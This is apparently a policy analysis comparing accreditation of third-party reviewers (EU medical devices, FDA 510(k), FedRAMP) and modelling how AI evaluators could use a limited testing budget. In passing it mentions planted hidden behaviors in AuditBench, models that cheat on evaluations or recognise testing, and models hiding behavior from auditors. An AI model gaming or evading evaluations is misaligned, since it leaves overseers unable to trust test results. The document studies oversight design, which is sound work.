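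Of the notified bodies that had certified a manufacturer's quality management system, 62% typically took 13 to 18 months to do so after signing the contract. When the manufacturer also needed a product certificate, 31% took 19 to 24 months and another 10% took longer. Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing* describes notified bodies as under pressure to do more assessments than they had resources for, until the EU relaxed the timetable.

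New notified bodies did not add capacity in proportion to their number. Yearly totals in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified bodies' association Team-NB, imply that its members issued about 2,400 certificates in 2023 and 4,800 in 2024. The number of notified bodies in the EU rose by less than a third between April 2023 and the end of 2024, so much of the growth came from bodies issuing more certificates each. In 2025, Team-NB had two more members, but the total for all members fell to about 4,300. Newly approved bodies also take a long time to start issuing certificates. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 bodies approved under the regulation had yet to issue a product certificate.

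Manufacturers cause much of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of their applications arrived complete. A Commission survey from August 2025 found that files spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. In a 15-month process, the notified body would have the file for about six months, so doubling its speed would save about three months.

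Stricter entry rules probably caused part of the early shortage, but they don't explain why waits stayed long while the number of bodies grew by 36%. By then, the volume of applications and the state of the files seem to have mattered more. Entry rules still had some effect, because each body is approved for only certain kinds of device. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it fell outside the body's approved scope (30% of the reasons given). Lack of resources made up 6%, though an overworked body can also delay an application instead of refusing it.

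These figures don't measure whether the certificates are reliable. In May 2026, the Commission adopted new rules to make notified bodies more consistent, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*. The medical device regulation may also have reduced the number of products. More than half of EU device companies have cut their ranges to cope with the complexity of the regulation and a parallel law on diagnostic tests, according to a consultancy study cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026).

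### Third-party review at the FDA

Most American manufacturers of lower-risk devices submit a "510(k)", an argument that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since 1997, the FDA has accredited private firms to review some of these submissions. A firm examines the file, has the manufacturer fix any problems, and sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information.

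Few manufacturers use this option. The unofficial 510k Database's *Third-Party Review* found that private reviewers had handled 3,434 of 166,200 submissions, or about 2.1%. Its data start in 1980, before the program existed, so the share since 1997 must be higher. But recent use is still low, since 67 third-party reviews would be less than 2% of the database's average of about 3,600 submissions a year.

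FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives the following figures:

| Fiscal year | Submissions | Average days with reviewer | Average days with FDA | FDA requests for more information | Rejected by FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 128 | 31 | 19 | 4 |
| 2024 | 68 | 121 | 29 | 19 | 1 |
| 2025 | 67 | 101 | 41 | 19 | 4 |
| 2026 (first half) | 43 | 90 | 17 | 7 | 0 |

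The times cover only submissions that the FDA cleared or rejected. The 2026 averages will probably rise, because 15 of that year's 43 submissions were still waiting for a decision. The reviewer's time includes the time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions.

The FDA has accredited nine firms, but two of them handled 244 of the 255 submissions. Entry rules are very unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the other seven firms have almost no work. Nearly all manufacturers go straight to the FDA instead, as the rules allow.

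The report counts 64 requests for more information across 233 completed submissions, or about one for every four. This is its nearest measure of how often FDA staff redid a private reviewer's work, which it doesn't count directly. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* describes an earlier FDA plan to end substantial re-review of almost all these files within three years, which suggests that such re-review had been common. As long as FDA staff repeat much of the review, the program saves them little time.

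Private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 completed submissions. The FDA cleared 203 and rejected nine, and the other 21 mostly ended in withdrawal. Reviewers could recommend every submission without being lenient, because they have manufacturers fix problems before sending a file to the FDA, and manufacturers may give up on the weakest files before then. The FDA still rejected about 4% of the 212 submissions it decided on the merits, so its final check did catch mistakes.

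### FedRAMP's assessors

A company that wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies has traditionally had to hire an accredited assessor and find an agency willing to sponsor it. The agency reviewed the assessor's report, and FedRAMP staff then made a final check. Other agencies could rely on the result, which is FedRAMP's clearest saving. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that by April 2023 FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, and 24 large agencies had used those authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service.

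Eight companies told GAO that they had spent between $300,000 and $3.7 million each on a first authorization, although they included different costs in their totals. One reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone. Sponsoring agencies mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 per service.

The process was also slow. FedRAMP planned for the agency route to take 16 to 18 weeks, according to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP* (2020). ExecutiveBiz's *RegScale CISO Discusses FedRAMP 20x* puts the traditional time at 18 to 24 months.

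Much of the delay came after the private assessors had finished. At the end of 2024, more than 100 services were waiting for FedRAMP's final check, but fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff worked on assessments. FedRAMP moved almost everyone to that work and cleared the backlog in six months, according to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). The average review time fell from a year to under 30 days. Cloud companies complained to GAO that assessors were inconsistent, but GAO did not list a shortage of assessors among the six main challenges in its report. The queue therefore seems to have come from rising demand and too few government reviewers, with little sign that strict entry rules for assessors contributed.

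Shorter queues do not prove that the reviews are as good. ProPublica investigated the authorization of GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors Microsoft had hired, privately admitted in 2020 that they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence because the companies they assess also pay them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

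FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours on GCC High over three years and still lacked basic diagrams of how it protected data. A later team also reported that it lacked confidence in the product's security. FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway in December 2024, largely because many agencies already used it, and attached a warning for them. It also put the assessor, Kratos, on a corrective plan that could end in loss of accreditation. Accreditation let FedRAMP discipline an assessor, but government reviewers still had to find the problem.

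### Automated checks in FedRAMP 20x

In March 2025, the government announced FedRAMP 20x, a process in which companies supply data on a set of security indicators instead of describing their security in documents that could run to thousands of pages. Software can check this data continuously. Companies also no longer need an agency sponsor. FedRAMP hopes to automate checks for more than 80% of its requirements, and pilot participants have received authorizations in under two months, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026).

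The reassigned staff probably deserve most of the credit for FedRAMP's faster authorizations in 2025, though FedTech partly credits automation. FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year by July, according to GSA (2025), the agency that runs it, while its automated pilot had produced only four.

The new process is only now reaching full use. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a Class C certification under the complete 2026 rules. Class C is roughly equivalent to the old moderate level. Nearly 100 more products have started the process. Agencies may be the next bottleneck, since most had not yet reviewed a 20x package in May (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026).

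FedRAMP certifies the security of a cloud service, so Perplexity's certificate is not evidence that the AI models behind its product lack dangerous capabilities or behave well.

### What carries over to AI testing

Accreditation adds capacity only if private review is the slowest stage:

**completed reviews = the smallest of (complete files, private reviews, final government checks)**

Suppose developers submit 100 complete files a year, private firms can review 80, and a government office can check 30 of those reviews. Only 30 reviews will be completed. Doubling the number of private firms would not change this, but adding government staff would. A federal center that reviewed every AI audit, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes, could have the problem FedRAMP had in 2024.

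Dropping the final check would remove that bottleneck, but nobody would catch mistakes like private reviewers recommending the nine devices that the FDA rejected. Checking a random sample in depth would be a reasonable compromise for routine audits. For the most dangerous models, checking every audit is probably worth the delay.

Governments should also expect a list of approved AI auditors to overstate capacity. Use of the FDA's program was voluntary, which left most accredited firms idle. The EU's compulsory certificates created plenty of work, but new certification bodies needed years to build up capacity. A compulsory audit law therefore needs either a long lead time or staggered deadlines. The accreditation body should also publish how many audits each firm completes.

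An AI developer that provides a model late, or without the documents an auditor needs, wastes the auditor's time, just as a device manufacturer does when it submits an incomplete file. Auditors could refuse to start the review period until the developer has supplied everything on an agreed list.

### Where AI testing differs

AI models change much faster than most medical devices. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra between June and September 2026. A certificate that took 13 months to issue would describe a model the company had probably replaced.

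FedRAMP's continuous checks are a better precedent, but only for some questions. Software can confirm that a developer still encrypts its model weights or that a safety filter is switched on. Evaluators have to test a new model's skill with viruses, because there is no setting that shows it.

Standards for AI are also less settled. A 510(k) reviewer can compare a new device with one already on the market. The EU Code of Practice allows a similar comparison with a "safe reference model", but this is least useful for a model with abilities that no earlier model had. FedRAMP had a long list of security controls and still ran into disputes over what companies had to supply. Microsoft's representative partly blamed the dispute over GCC High on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. An AI accreditation body would face many more such disputes and might approve auditors who use incompatible methods.

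The small number of clients is harder to fix. Notified bodies have received more than 600 applications each on average, so most could lose a customer without much harm. Only about ten companies might need a frontier AI audit, and an auditor that worked for three of them would lose about a third of its business if one left. Such a market could hardly support 53 specialist firms. Accounting and security companies could spread the risk by auditing AI developers alongside their other clients, but a firm that tests only frontier models would still depend on a few developers, even with a license.

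## A worked comparison of the methods on one testing budget

The example in this section is invented. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models in a year and evaluators want to test each one in four risk areas, for a total of 120 model-risk pairs. A full test of one pair takes 6 tester-weeks. Testing every pair fully would take 720 tester-weeks, but evaluators have only 240, enough for 40 full tests.

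Twelve of the 120 pairs hide a serious fault, such as a dangerous skill or a habit of deceiving users. Nobody knows which twelve. A full test has a 90% chance of finding a fault that is there, so for any method:

**faults found = faults in the tested pairs × chance that a test finds a fault**

### What each method finds

Evaluators who choose 40 pairs at random test a third of all the pairs, so they can expect to include four of the twelve faults. They find 90% of those, or 3.6 on average.

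With triage, they rank the pairs by apparent risk and test the top 40. If eight faults are among those 40, they find 7.2 on average. They miss the other four however good their tests are, because they don't test those pairs.

Running an automated screen on every pair takes 60 tester-weeks, at half a tester-week each, and leaves 180, enough for 30 full tests. Suppose the screen flags 80% of the faulty pairs and 20% of the harmless ones. It then flags 9.6 faulty pairs and 21.6 harmless ones, about 31 in all. Evaluators can test 30 of these and find 8.3 faults. If the screen flags only half of the faulty pairs, they find about 5.4 faults.

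A shared test suite might cut a test from 6 weeks to 4 and lower its chance of finding a fault from 90% to 75%. Evaluators could then test 60 randomly chosen pairs, which contain an average of six faults, and would find 4.5 of those faults on average.

Evaluators who don't coordinate may repeat each other's work. If a quarter of the 40 tests are repeats, evaluators test only 30 different pairs and find 2.7 faults. Coordination would bring that back to 3.6 if organizing it took no time. Avoiding the repeats frees 60 tester-weeks, so evaluators still find more than 2.7 faults as long as organizing takes less time than that. However, no pair then gets a second test to check the first.

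Licensing increases the budget itself. If new auditors add 120 tester-weeks and their tests have a 70% chance of finding a fault, their 20 tests find 1.4 faults and raise the total to 5.0. A common fund that added 120 weeks of work by fully skilled testers would raise the total to 5.4.

| Method | Faults found | Coverage | Depth (chance of finding a fault) | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.6 | 40 pairs | 90% | Developers cannot steer the choice |
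| Triage | 7.2 | 40 pairs | 90% | Weaker if developers' own measurements set the order |
| Screen that catches 80% | 8.3 | All 120 screened, 30 tested fully | 72% for pairs that get every test they need | Weaker if a developer's model does the screening |
| Screen that catches 50% | 5.4 | All 120 screened, about 28 tested fully | 45% | As above |
| Shared suite | 4.5 | 60 pairs | 75% | Evaluators share blind spots |
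| No coordination | 2.7 | 30 pairs, some tested twice | 90%, or more where a second test adds something | Some pairs get two opinions |
| Coordination | 3.6 | 40 pairs | 90% | Each pair gets one opinion |
| New auditors | 5.0 | 60 pairs | 90% for 40 pairs, 70% for 20 | Weaker if developers choose lenient auditors |

These figures are averages, and chance could easily move any of them by one or two faults in a single year. Evaluators therefore could not tell from one year's results whether a shared suite (4.5) really beats random choice (3.6). The gap between random choice and a good screen is large enough to show up within a few years.

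The table also counts faults that evaluators discover, whether or not anyone else hears of them. If the terms for the screened tests let developers suppress one finding in seven, the public would learn of about 7.1 faults, slightly fewer than triage would reveal if evaluators could publish everything.

### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

The screen's lead over triage is fragile. Any one of these changes is enough to remove it:

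- The screen catches fewer than 67% of faulty pairs, instead of 80%.
- It flags more than about 24% of harmless pairs, instead of 20%, so that false alarms crowd out real faults.
- It takes more than 0.7 tester-weeks per pair, instead of 0.5. That is one extra working day.

Triage depends just as heavily on how many faults its rule puts near the top. With six faults among the 40 tested pairs instead of eight, evaluators find 5.4. With four, triage is no better than a random draw. A rule that ranks models in the wrong order, as one based on training compute can, could do worse.

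The best available check on the screen's 80% figure is AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of models with planted behaviors. Their agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. A screen with that success rate would lead testers to about 3.8 faults, hardly more than random choice would. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best tool, and a screen that matched this rate would lead testers to 6.3 faults.

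On the easiest group of models, the best tool reached 86.6%, which would yield 8.8 faults in the example. The 22.2% average on the hardest group would yield only 2.4, so evaluators would do better there to cancel the screen and draw pairs at random. These figures leave out any full tests left over after evaluators have examined every flagged pair, but those tests would add at most about half a fault.

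AuditBench is an imperfect guide to how well a screen would perform. Its agent had ten guesses to identify a single planted behavior, whereas a screen only has to flag that something is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model, so their results can't be used to check the assumed 20% false-alarm rate.

Evaluators would struggle to notice a bad screen from their own results. If the screen catches only half of all faulty pairs, and evaluators spend three full tests a year on pairs it cleared, those tests have only about a 17% chance of finding a fault. Evaluators can find out much faster whether the screen works by running it on models with planted faults.

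The shared suite loses its advantage over random choice if a test still takes 5 weeks, or if the test's chance of finding a fault falls to 60%. In the earlier invented example of shared suites, five evaluators who each tested 20 models saved only 19% of their work. The same saving here would shorten a test to about 4.9 weeks and raise the number of faults found from 3.6 to 3.7.

New auditors help less if they hire from existing evaluators. Losing a week of an experienced tester's work lowers the total by more than a newcomer's week raises it, so the total falls below 3.6 if more than 93 of the 120 new weeks come out of the original 240.

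The assumption that a full test catches 90% of faults may be the most generous in the example. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex, because agents and groups of agents introduce more sources of variation. If a full test catches only 60% of faults, random choice finds 2.4 faults, triage 4.8 and the screen 5.5. The methods rank in the same order, but it becomes more useful to have a second team repeat a test that found nothing. For a randomly chosen pair, a repeat can be expected to find 11% as many faults as a test of a new pair when tests catch 90% of faults, and 43% as many when they catch 60%. Both figures assume that the two teams' mistakes are unrelated.

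### Combining methods

In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to combine several kinds of assessment, with the mix depending partly on how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability and on the company's in-house expertise. In the example, some combinations do much better than others.

**Triage and screening.** Triage adds little to screening when evaluators can test nearly every flagged pair. Testing flagged pairs in triage order raises the number of faults found only from 8.3 to about 8.5. But with a budget of 150 tester-weeks, screening leaves enough time to fully test only 15 of the 31 flagged pairs. Choosing those 15 by triage ranking instead of at random raises the number of faults found from 4.2 to 6.1. These results assume that the screen and the ranking make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same general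 benchmarks, both could miss a model with one unusual skill.

**Screening and a shared suite.** The shared suite helps evaluators who choose pairs at random but hurts those who already have a good screen. With the suite, evaluators who screen can test all 31 flagged pairs with weeks to spare, but each test is more likely to miss the fault. Even if they spend the spare weeks on pairs that the screen cleared, the total falls from 8.3 to 7.5. Evaluators should therefore use the quicker shared suite for screening, then the deepest test that fits the budget for the flagged pairs.

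**Two screens.** A second screen helps only if it needs much less human time than the first. Petri's summaries and ordinary chat exposed different behaviors in AuditBench, which suggests running both kinds of screen. But a second half-week screen of every pair would take another 60 tester-weeks, enough time for ten full tests. Evaluators would then find 7.6 faults instead of 8.3, even if the two screens' mistakes were unrelated and evaluators started with the pairs that both had flagged.

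**Screening and new auditors.** New auditors find 1.4 more faults when pairs are chosen at random, but only about 0.6 more when pairs are screened. Experienced evaluators have already tested almost all the flagged pairs, so the new auditors mostly examine pairs that the screen cleared, and fewer than 3% of those have a fault. Improving the screen would help more, because the new auditors find few of the 2.4 faulty pairs that it misses.

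A screen also changes which tests are worth repeating. A flagged pair has about a 31% chance of containing a fault, and still has a 4.3% chance after a clean full test. A pair that the screen cleared has a 2.7% chance. Once evaluators have tested every flagged pair, they would therefore do better to have a second team retest some that passed their first test than to start on the cleared pairs, as long as the second team has at least a 57% chance of catching what the first missed.

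Brundage and colleagues suggest checking audits with a similar repeat by a separate auditor who has equivalent access. A repeat could expose a careless or lenient evaluator as well as an unlucky one. It is least useful when both teams miss a fault for the same reason. For example, a model that hides its behavior from one team may hide it from the next, and Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn when they are being tested.

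### How realistic the assumed effort is

Six tester-weeks for one model in one risk area is within the range of the published figures in the first section, but that range is wide, from under 4 tester-weeks for the Hugging Face investigation to about 100 for Apollo Research's pilot. The example's whole yearly budget would cover only two assessments like Apollo Research's.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest assurance level could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one at the next level could cost $1 million or more. At the $10,000 per tester-week assumed earlier for a common fund, the lowest-level audit would take 30 to 60 tester-weeks if all the money went to labor. Split evenly across four risk areas, that is 7.5 to 15 tester-weeks each, though such an audit also includes interviews and a review of company documents.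 At 15 tester-weeks per test, random choice finds only 1.4 faults and the screen finds 3.3.

Headcount overstates testing capacity because evaluators spend much of their time on research and on building tests, and a specialist in deception cannot take over a virologist's work. By headcount alone, the example looks too pessimistic, since about 16 people working 46 weeks a year could supply all 720 tester-weeks. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at about 15 to 20 in January 2026, so one organization of that size could cover every pair if it did nothing else. They also think the field can achieve broad coverage at the lower assurance levels if it draws on new talent.

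Short access windows are a tighter limit. Six tester-weeks are 30 working days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Two people could finish the work in that time. Finishing it in the four days that SecureBio had with Astra would take eight people, and some steps cannot run in parallel. miclchen also reports that Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

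Even a well-staffed institute may be unable to test the final version of a system properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that this configuration blocked all the verified high-severity ways of getting hacking help from the model. Testers can also lose time during an evaluation; Brundage and colleagues mention software bugs that appear only after hours of testing and model updates that invalidate earlier results. If such problems waste a tenth of the 240 tester-weeks, random choice finds 3.2 faults instead of 3.6.

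Refused access does the most damage to the methods that choose their targets well. Suppose developers refuse access to a third of the pairs, and faults are as common in those as in the rest. Random choice still finds 3.6 faults, because 80 pairs remain and evaluators can test only 40. Triage finds 5.4 instead of 7.2, and the screen finds 6.1 instead of 8.3, because evaluators can no longer test some of the pairs they most want to test. The losses would be greater if the developers with the most dangerous models were also the most likely to refuse.
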